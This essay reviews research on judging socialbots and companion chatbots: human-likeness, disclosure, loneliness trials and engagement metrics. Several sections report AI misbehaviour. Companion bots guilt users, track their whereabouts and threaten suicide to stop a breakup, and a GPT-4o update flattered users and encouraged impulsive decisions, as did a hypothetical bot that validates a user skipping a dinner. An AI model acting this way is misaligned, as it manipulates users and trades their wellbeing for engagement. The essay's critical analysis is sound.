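A single vote also hides disagreements between groups of people. Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, addressed this in 2025 with a leaderboard called HUMAINE. More than 20,000 people in the United States and Britain held multi-turn conversations with pairs of models and compared them overall and on several qualities. Prolific recruited people from many demographic groups and weighted the results to match the population. Preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic it examined, so a ranking based mostly on young volunteers may not hold for older users.

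Participants called a tie on overall preference in only about 10% of comparisons, but on trust, ethics and safety they did so in about 65%. An ordinary conversation may give people little evidence of whether a model is trustworthy, so a high overall preference may not indicate trust. The participants were paid testers, so the results may not fully apply to people who talk to a model because they want to.

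Developers can also estimate satisfaction from what users type or say during the conversation, which avoids relying on the few who leave a rating. Venkatesh and colleagues made an early attempt with 60,000 rated conversations, using features such as duration and the words on each side. Their best predictions correlated at 0.35 with the real ratings and had a typical error of 1.34 stars. Always guessing the average would have given an error of about 1.5 stars, so the model hardly helped to predict the rating of any single conversation.

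By 2023, Johnston and colleagues had a program that looked for more specific signs, such as users complaining that the bot had misunderstood, repeated itself or changed the subject. Combining these signs with other measures improved the predictions. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), working with Microsoft, used a language model to read conversations that users had rated, list the reasons for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and turn them into a checklist for scoring new conversations. Unlike a star rating, the checklist lets a developer see why a conversation scored badly, though it works best when users show their feelings.

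## Do people prefer chatbots that seem human?

People enjoyed talking to See and colleagues' small chatbot almost as much as talking to a human, but rated it far less human. Judging socialbots by enjoyment and by human-likeness can therefore give different results. However, this was a weak 2019 chatbot playing an assigned character, so the result is limited evidence about today's chatbots.

Users who know a chatbot is a machine may like or dislike its human manner. Mistaking it for a person can also change how users interpret what it says, so the two cases should be considered separately.

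### How people treat a machine they know about

Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Chat*, analysed 8,650 spoken conversations between Alexa users and one of the 2021 Alexa Prize finalists. The users knew that they were talking to a machine, yet about 65% of their questions and requests were social, such as asking for its opinions or stories about itself. They also expected it to understand indirect answers. About 21% of their answers to its yes-or-no questions contained neither "yes" nor "no". One user, asked about ordering food online, answered "I do drive through", which a person would understand as a no.

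The same users were much more abrupt than people usually are with one another. In 9.3% of cases they ignored the bot's opening question about their day and brought up their own topic. One user, asked about a favourite ice cream flavour, replied "Let's talk about aliens." The median user turn was three words long, compared with 21 for the bot. In 38.9% of conversations users called out "Alexa" at least once, often after a misunderstanding, as if giving orders to the voice assistant again.

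The Alexa conversations only partly fit Reeves and Nass's finding that people respond to computers much as they do to one another. Some users disliked being asked to pretend the bot was human. When it mentioned eating chicken salad sandwiches, one asked how a computer could eat. Requests for information or a task also led to higher ratings on average than social questions, though the bot may simply have handled those requests better.

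Soper and colleagues conclude that socialbots should not strictly mimic human conversation. People can be unpleasant or refuse a topic, whereas a socialbot is meant to give its user a good time. This advice is sensible, but it is based on how people behaved with one bot. Researchers have to compare more and less human versions of a bot to find out whether people prefer a human manner.

### Scoring the tone of a reply

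Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, made that comparison with a score called HumT, short for "human-like tone". The score depends on what sort of speaker a text suggests. A language model, in this case the old and fairly small GPT-2, calculates how probable the text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said":

```
HumT(s) = ln( [P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)] / P("It said" + s) )
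```

If the two human versions of "Hello!" are together 1.2 times as probable as the "It said" version (an invented figure), the score is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. A string of computer code gets a negative score because its "It said" version is more probable. Texts with warm words and pronouns, especially "I", tend to score high, while texts with long words and analytical language tend to score low. Four students who labelled texts by hand largely agreed on which ones sounded human, and the scores matched their labels better than chance.

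Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples, including five collections that pair replies to the same prompt and record which one was preferred. The preferred replies were slightly less human-like in all five. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries. The preferred replies in PRISM had an average score of 0.04, and the rejected ones 0.08. Since e^0.04 / e^0.08 is about 0.96, the preferred replies were 4% less human-like. In the other collections the gap was 1% or 2%.

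The pattern in PRISM held for topics such as religion, relationships and elections, but it may not hold for greetings. There the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, although the difference is not statistically significant. A preference for human-like greetings is plausible, since many people would probably rather read "Hi! How can I help you?" than "State your query." This uncertainty matters for socialbot designers because socialbots exchange greetings much more often than coding assistants do.

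Differences in answer quality may also explain the small gaps, since the two replies in a pair often came from different models and one was often better. For example, one prompt asked for a file to set up a server. A Llama model opened with a greeting and an assurance that it was a responsible and honest assistant, while GPT-3.5 supplied the file. GPT-3.5's reply had the lower HumT score, but it would probably have won in any tone. On one mathematics benchmark, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a preference for correct answers would look like a preference for less human ones. One of the five collections, UltraFeedback, also records the choices of an AI rather than of people.

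Cheng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of tone by training a version of Llama 3 to sound less human. They selected 500 prompts on which its replies differed noticeably from the original model's. Annotators preferred the less human reply for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%. If these preferences had been random, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 30% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show a preference in either direction.

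The annotators' comments are more informative than the totals. Those who chose the less human replies found them less wordy, and some disliked an AI that apologised or pretended to care. Others chose the original replies because they were friendly and engaging. Tone and content still varied together, because a reply without pleasantries can give more information in fewer words. Cheng and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate.

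All these comparisons concern single replies, which seriously limits their use for judging conversation. It is also unclear how well automatic scores match users' perceptions. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* describes a pilot study with three chatbots in which an automated measure of human-likeness did not agree well with people's impressions. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) tested another automatic measure, covering several turns of conversation, and reports better agreement in an experiment with 1,101 people. The larger study deserves more weight, but it supports its own measure, not HumT.

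### Making a chatbot more human in six countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, studied whole conversations. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The participants knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions prevented it from claiming to have a body or emotions. Almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike.

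On the questionnaire, 75% also rated the chatbot as conscious. But when the researchers asked people to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The most common subject was the flow of the conversation (32.1%). Others were how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%), its speed (22.5%) and authenticity (18.4%). The 75% figure is probably high largely because the questionnaire asked about consciousness directly.

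These answers also help interpret the finding that 76.2% of the participants wanted an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used. Taken alone, this is the best evidence that people want human-likeness, but many participants may have meant that they wanted a smoother conversation with something that understood them better. People can want that without wanting a machine that makes typos or talks about eating sandwiches.

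The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They tested four versions of a chatbot, combining human or machine presentation with sociable or unsociable behavior. The versions with human presentation had a name such as Alex and a picture of a person, used casual language and emojis, and varied the length and speed of their replies. Those with machine presentation had a picture of a robot and answered quickly in a neutral, even style. The sociable versions were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's manner, while the unsociable ones kept to facts and the task.

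People rated the version with both sets of human features 0.386 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. Human presentation alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the combined gain was about the sum of the two. This gain is modest for such a thorough redesign, perhaps because GPT-4o already seemed fairly human.

The combined version of the redesign had a statistically significant effect on perceived human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results don't quite support the abstract's claim that the redesign raised perceived human-likeness "across all sampled countries".

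Those results also don't show that the redesign failed in the other three countries. With about 100 people per version in each country, the standard error of the difference is about 0.17 points, so a true effect of 0.386 points would reach significance only about 63% of the time. If the effect were that size in all six countries, about four would be expected to show a significant result, and three did. The experiment is good evidence of an average effect, but each country's sample is too small to provide good evidence about that country alone.

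### More talk, but no more trust

People wrote about a quarter of a standard deviation more to the most humanlike version of the bot than to the least humanlike. The most humanlike version also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, and people may have written longer replies because they received longer messages. As with the Alexa Prize, the amount people say doesn't necessarily show how good the conversation was.

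Making the chatbot more humanlike did not change how much people trusted it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave people points worth real money and let them decide how many out of 100 to entrust to the AI. The averages for the most and least humanlike versions were practically identical, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. This may be because the human features also left ratings of the bot's competence and intelligence unchanged, and people deciding whether to rely on something presumably care more about its abilities than its name.

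In customer service, *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots* (2025) similarly found that customers accepted a chatbot more readily when its conversation was competent, but not when it was warm. Warmth did make dealing with the chatbot seem less risky.

The averages may also hide opposite reactions in different countries. Brazilian users of humanlike versions were more inclined to use AI again, to trust it and to see it as a friend. Japanese users were less inclined to do each of these when the bot had humanlike presentation without sociability. I would not rely much on these results, and the researchers themselves call the country comparisons exploratory. They compared three redesigned versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. That makes 108 comparisons, of which about five would be significant by chance alone.

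The experiment shows that a designer can make a chatbot seem more human without making people trust it more. Enjoyment was not one of the six outcomes it measured, so it is unclear whether the humanlike versions were more pleasant to talk to.

### The uncanny valley

Human-likeness might also appeal to people up to a point and then put them off. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost human. Then it seems eerie, and people like it much less until the resemblance is close to perfect. This drop in liking is called the uncanny valley.

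*Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?* (Skjuve, Haugstveit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the uncanny valley effect and reports that it is conflicting even for robots. Some studies found the effect with prosthetic hands and robot faces. For chatbots, the paper cites an experiment by Ciechanowski and colleagues, who found less support for the effect with a text-only bot, which has no face to disturb users, than with one that had an animated figure.

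Skjuve and colleagues also ran a small test of whether confusion about whether a partner is human feels eerie and makes a conversation less enjoyable. Twenty-eight people chatted with "Ann", who was either the chatbot Mitsuku or a real woman, and the researchers misled some of them about which. The misled participants did not enjoy the conversation less, but with so few people the test could only have detected a very large effect.

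The six-country experiment is a much bigger test of the uncanny valley in text, although its designers were not looking for the effect. Trust in the money game did not dip for any of the four versions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest the uncanny valley as one explanation for the Japanese reaction. This has some appeal, since a bot with a human name and casual style but no warmth only partly imitates a person, but chance explains the result about as well.

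A humanlike machine might also disturb people by seeming to have experiences of its own. Soper and colleagues cite work by Gray and Wegner, who found that computers unsettle people when they seem able to taste food or feel sad, but not when they can look up the weather or book a table. If this explanation is right, better imitation would not solve the problem, because it would make a bot's claims to such experiences more convincing.

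Users' complaints fit this account better than they fit Mori's curve. People objected to the remark about sandwiches because a computer had made it, not because of its wording. The apologies annoyed Cheng and colleagues' annotators for the same reason.

The evidence about voice is weaker. The Alexa Prize bots all used Alexa's voice, so their conversations cannot show whether users would like a more human one or find it disturbing. The nine speech systems that Li and colleagues tested had logical content but unconvincing rhythm and emotion, which is roughly the kind of mismatch Mori would expect to unsettle people. But listeners in that study judged whether speakers were human and did not rate how pleasant the voices were. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that speech may provoke stronger reactions than text, but they studied typed conversations, which cannot test this.

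### Sales calls and donations

In the studies so far, users knew or could easily tell that they were talking to a machine. Other researchers have varied what people believe, often for commercial or charitable purposes. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, made by either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

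A fall of that size would put the disclosed bot at about 0.8 times the sales of an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203 = 0.81). Luo, quoted in *Artificial intelligence can improve sales by four times* (2019), says customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. But purchases measure what the seller wants, and a customer who quickly ends an unwanted sales call may have had a better experience than one who buys.

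Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, had a chatbot ask 790 people to donate to charity and gave it one of two identities. People who thought they were talking to a computer were less likely to donate. That belief may not have caused the difference, because the researchers could influence what people believed but not assign it. Someone who found the conversation poor may have been more likely both to suspect a machine and to refuse.

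Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot does not always do harm. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2020), in *The Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma*, ran two experiments with imagined service situations and found that disclosure could have good or bad effects, depending on the service. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew their interviewer was an AI found the conversation relaxed, pleasant and natural on average, though the researchers had set a fairly easy target of ratings above the middle of the scale.

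### The same answers under two labels

A clean test of disclosure keeps the words the same and changes only what people believe about them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did this with 492 students in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Each student answered a series of questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions, a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. The exchange seemed live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from real students and others from PaLM 2, an older Google model that answered as six students it had invented.

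Afterwards, the participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant more closeness. When everybody believed that the partner was human and the questions were personal, participants felt closer to the partner if the answers came from the AI than if they came from real students (4.48 against 3.85). For small talk, the real students scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference was not significant.

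The AI seems to have done better on the personal questions by revealing more. Its answers contained a larger share of words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The personal details the AI shared were about fictional students.

The researchers then told other participants that their partner was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. Average closeness after the personal questions was 3.72 with this label and 4.17 with the human label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also wrote shorter answers when they thought a machine would read them. Even with the AI label, closeness rose by about one point during the exchange.

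The paper's full title adds that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that both kinds of answer scored about 3.7 under the AI label, so the AI's lead disappeared. But the label's effect on that lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The evidence that an AI label lowers closeness is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes the AI's advantage.

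### People who want to talk to a machine

How much people mark down a message for coming from a machine also depends on the person receiving it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that participants in earlier studies often rated AI's supportive messages above those of humans, by an average of 0.55 standard deviations in one meta-analysis. In most of those studies, participants did not know where the messages came from and could not choose the source.

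In two experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Most chose the AI (69.6% in one experiment and 63.2% in the other). Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgmental, but thought a person might be very slightly more supportive. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these choices, and told participants which partner they had. Participants talked for five minutes with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant.

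The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience. Among those who had wanted the AI, those who got it rated their enjoyment about 1.1 points higher than those who got a person. People who had wanted a human but got the AI enjoyed the conversation no more than people with human partners did. They did not get worse replies, since a language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had chosen the AI.

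The title again slightly overstates the results. People who got the AI against their wishes were still about half a point more satisfied than people with human partners, though they did not enjoy the conversation more. The human partners were also strangers who had just been asked to be supportive, so the comparison shows little about talking to a friend.

Shi, Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people got the partner they had chosen. But getting their choice made no significant difference for people assigned to a human, and it should have if getting one's choice were enough to improve a conversation. A more likely explanation is that people who choose an AI already like talking to one. The researchers assigned partners at random, but this does not rule out that explanation because they could not assign preferences.

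### What it means when a label lowers the rating

If people rate the same words lower because they know a machine wrote them, their ratings reflect more than the words. A developer who tests a bot on people who think it is human will then overestimate how much its users will like it, at least where the law requires a notice that it is a bot. Testing the bot with the same notice its users will see avoids this problem. Bots being compared also need the same label, or the one more easily mistaken for a person may get higher ratings.

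A designer who cares only about ratings or sales therefore has a motive to deceive. When the deception works, the two standards agree, but only because the user falsely believes the bot is human. This agreement gives no reason to make a bot human-like if it admits to being a machine.

When a message states a fact, a lower rating after it is labelled as a chatbot's often does reflect prejudice, and the rating without the label is the true one. The melting point of tungsten is the same whoever supplies it, although a user who knows that chatbots make mistakes has some reason to check. Sympathy is different because "I'm so sorry" is worth something partly because the speaker is sorry, so a person who values it less from a machine need not be making a mistake. Nor is it unfair for people to feel less close to a student simulated by PaLM 2 once they learn that the student is fictional.

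The size of the penalty is probably not fixed, either. Kleinert and colleagues collected their data in spring 2024, and Luo and colleagues studied sales calls made before ChatGPT existed. In Shi, Fang and colleagues' experiments, talking to an AI for five minutes raised people's ratings of its emotional support by about a point. After the conversation, those who had wanted a human rated the AI as highly as those who had wanted the AI did at the start. Of the people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

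## When a pleasing conversation does not serve the user

Someone who enjoys the first five minutes with an AI and keeps choosing it may have hundreds of such conversations. Each one can succeed by the experience standard even if their combined effect on the user is poor.

### Seven good evenings

A hypothetical user, Nadia, has moved to a new city for work. She talks to a socialbot every evening for a week, seven hours in total, and rates the conversations 4.7 out of five stars on average. On Monday she asks for help answering a colleague who has invited her to dinner, and the bot drafts a friendly acceptance. On Thursday, the day of the dinner, she is tired and tells the bot she would rather stay in. It replies that she deserves a quiet night, and she cancels. By Sunday she has spoken to nobody outside work and feels lonelier than she did a week before.

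The user's engagement and satisfaction are both excellent. The socialbot even looks useful, because it gave her the reply she wanted on Monday and the agreement she wanted on Thursday. Only her wellbeing has suffered, and the company would not see that in its records.

A second user with the same records might be recovering from an operation and would otherwise have watched television alone. Seven hours of chat may have done him some good. The two users differ in what they would have done instead, which a company cannot learn even from complete logs.

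### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship with its users does them any good. They needed versions of one model that differed in this respect and as little as possible in others. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that shifts those numbers towards jokes, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. If h is the model's internal state and v is the vector, the altered state is

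```
h' = h + λ × v
```

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is warmest and most sociable at λ = 1, and is cold and formal at λ = −1. Adjusting λ gives finer control than a prompt, and users can less easily talk the model out of the set behaviour. In a preliminary study with 297 people, replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and they remained coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talked to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned the versions at random and also assigned the subject, either personal matters or British politics.

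On 100-point scales, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones. A developer who compared the versions after a single conversation would have badly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth.

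Mood followed a similar course. Averaged over the month, conversations with the relationship-seeking versions left people about 2.5 points more positive than those with the other versions. The effect of a conversation on mood shrank by 0.12 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and by 0.04 for the others, though the smaller decline was not significant. At those rates, the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions would have fallen from about 3.3 points at the start to 1.8 at the end.

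Attachment did not fade over the month. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher. This sadness increased in all groups. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and it is not unhealthy to be sorry that something pleasant is ending. But participants felt less understood by the AI over the same weeks, which one would not expect in a growing friendship. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

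Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a distinction from addiction research. They found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. The pattern includes anyone whose wanting trended up while their liking trended down, so it falls far short of a diagnosis.

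The researchers measured health with established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small benefit or harm. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

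Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so these results only compare kinds of chatbot. To test whether a month of conversation was better than almost none, the researchers used a separate trial in which 1,506 participants talked to the AI only once. They did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the claim that four weeks of use brought no benefit is less certain than the claim that a warmer manner brought none.

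Appeal and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5. The warmest version put people off, much as Mori's curve would predict. The researchers also scored 100 models on the same scale. Newer models were more relationship-seeking than older ones, and the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. Commercial chatbots have therefore been moving towards the setting users found most attractive.

### A year on Character.AI

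A month is short compared with how long committed users keep chatting. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. They invited them back about a year later, but only 439 returned.

Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start mostly still did so. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The size of this path is the product of its two steps. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 less time in company, and one standard deviation more time in company went with about 0.14 higher wellbeing:

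```
−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02
```

This is a very small association. According to the paper's abstract, reduced contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, but the paper's figures don't support this. The part of the link not explained by reduced contact was −0.06. Although not statistically significant, that is still the best estimate, and it means reduced contact accounts for only about a quarter of the total link.

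The design also cannot show that chatbots caused anything. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only at the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and wellbeing it was supposed to connect. A person whose friends moved away during the year, and who then turned to Character.AI for company, would produce the same pattern. The researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start, which helps but would not reveal such a change. They also corrected for known differences between people who returned and people who didn't (the heaviest users were less likely to return), but they could not correct for differences that weren't measured.

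Another year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries to see whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. An increase in social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that lonelier people turn to AI and that doing so may make them lonelier still. The second claim is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on which measure is used.

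### Companions that won't say goodbye

Some products seem to pursue engagement much more crudely. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats.

The companions regularly ended their messages with a question, so the conversation never reached a natural stop. See and colleagues' participants enjoyed a bot that asked many questions, but here the questions made it harder to leave. Other messages appealed to the user's conscience. When one student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion sent a woman notifications asking where she was while she was visiting her boyfriend. When one user said she wanted to break up, the chatbot threatened suicide.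 She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another.

A sample of sixteen volunteers, recruited partly through online forums, can show that such messages exist but not how common they are. Chen and Hiniker call them deceptive design that serves the company at the user's expense. That may be right about the endless questions and the notifications. The suicide threat is less clear, because another user had based that character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, and the model may simply have been playing the part. The company is still responsible for what its product sends people, but a badly supervised character needs a different remedy from a retention strategy.

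Participants also described comfort. One man felt that his companion understood the difficulties he had in his family as an autistic person, and he thought the subscription was worth the money. A woman travelling alone sent her companion a photograph, and it recommended a good restaurant nearby, which she found did exist. Every participant who stayed in a relationship would presumably have given it a decent rating, including some who felt pressured to stay.

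### Trials in which loneliness fell

The best evidence in favour of companion chatbots comes from randomised experiments. In one of several studies reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing. The chatbot also helped more than people had expected.

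In a longer study, researchers asked people to talk to a friendly, GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The 314 who finished were on average about 6 points less lonely after each session than before it. They were also less lonely after their sessions than 362 others who only filled in the questionnaire.

The relief seems to have been short-lived. Loneliness fell by about one point a day over the week, and by slightly more among people who had no chatbot. If every 6-point drop had lasted until the next day, the average score, which started in the thirties, would have been close to zero by the end of the week. Each session was probably worth having for the short-term relief, but the sessions had no detectable cumulative effect over the week.

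Studies with older people are encouraging but weak. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes one in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used Amazon's voice assistant for three months. Their loneliness decreased a little, and more among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One man used his to call a niece he had not seen for a long time. In cases like his, a relative provided the company and the assistant only placed the call. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants in total and found no significant effect on loneliness. The confidence interval ran from an enormous reduction to a large increase, so the result does not show whether these agents reduce loneliness or increase it.

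According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, the evidence that chatbots delivering a structured course of therapy reduce symptoms in the short term is stronger than the evidence for open-ended companions. But a program that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy has a specific task, so its success is a poor guide to what a socialbot will do.

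### Better than what?

Many of these findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared chatbots with different things. A chatbot did better than sitting alone for 15 minutes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) instead compared a chatbot with word games, played for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason for caution about calling companions addictive.

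UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-year students who spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the AI did no better than the journal. A fellow student may become a friend, which gives the human partner an advantage that a chatbot could not gain by conversing better.

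In the most direct test of what chatbots displace, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants. Some stopped for two weeks and a control group stopped for one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. Compared with the control group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and interacted with more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

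Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company, and more than 84% used it mainly for productivity. Some said afterwards that without it they had taken their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues. A correct answer from a chatbot can therefore replace a conversation with another person. The study suggests that a chatbot can be useful without being good for the user's wellbeing, though the effect was small. The participants also knew they had given up ChatGPT and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which could have biased their questionnaire answers.

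Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. The clearest benefits appeared within minutes of a conversation, while the studies that found no effect or a harmful one mostly lasted weeks or months. Differences between users probably matter too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), wellbeing was lower among people with few social ties who turned to AI companions for emotional support. This does not prove harm, because people may seek support when they are already doing badly. Still, an average effect near zero could hide benefits for some users and harm to others.

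The trials suggest that a companion chatbot gives mild, temporary comfort to someone who would otherwise be alone, but is worse than spending the time with other people. They give little support to the idea that such programs cure loneliness, and not much more to the idea that they severely harm the average user. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or voice, on personal or impersonal subjects. Neither the medium nor the type of subject significantly affected loneliness, contact with people or dependence on the AI.

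### How approval produces flattery

Nadia's bot agreed that she should stay at home, and she liked it for agreeing. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, follows naturally from training a model on their approval. If people choose the agreeable reply even slightly more often than they should, preference alignment makes the model more agreeable, even if nobody intended that.

Companies combine several reward signals, so the replies that training favors depend on how much weight each signal has. Suppose a user announces a plan to leave a steady job and sell candles. With invented numbers, a frank reply might score 0.8 on a reward for quality and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up ratings from users, while a gushing reply might score 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on expected ratings.

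| Weight on quality and on thumbs-up | Frank reply | Gushing reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The replies and the users are the same in both rows. Giving approval more weight is enough to make training favour the worse answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

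OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions. The company later called this the wrong decision.

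This was a fairly pure failure of the experience standard. OpenAI asked people who were using the model for their own purposes whether they liked it, and they did. Their answers were better evidence than paid raters or a two-minute contest can provide, but they were still misleading. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

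### What the companies count

OpenAI set out its aims more fully in August 2025 in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The same day, ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, which some companion-chatbot laws now require.

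This is a better target than conversation length, which Amazon and Microsoft both pursued with their socialbots. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that the product is useful. People often do return for that reason, but they also return because they are lonely, because the bot has asked them to, or because they have stopped asking anyone else. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the wish for more AI companionship grew in people who were enjoying the conversations less. Return rates don't distinguish between these reasons, and a company that depends on subscriptions has a financial incentive to assume that people return because the product is useful.

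From outside, it is hard to tell how much practice has changed since. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues write in *Position* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what users did or helped with the problem they brought. In summer 2026, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues were still calling, in *Long-term Measurements*, for measures of how users change, records of conversations over long periods, and training methods that take both into account. Their group includes three researchers at Google, and people inside a leading laboratory would hardly need to argue for these things if they were already routine.

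### Asking later

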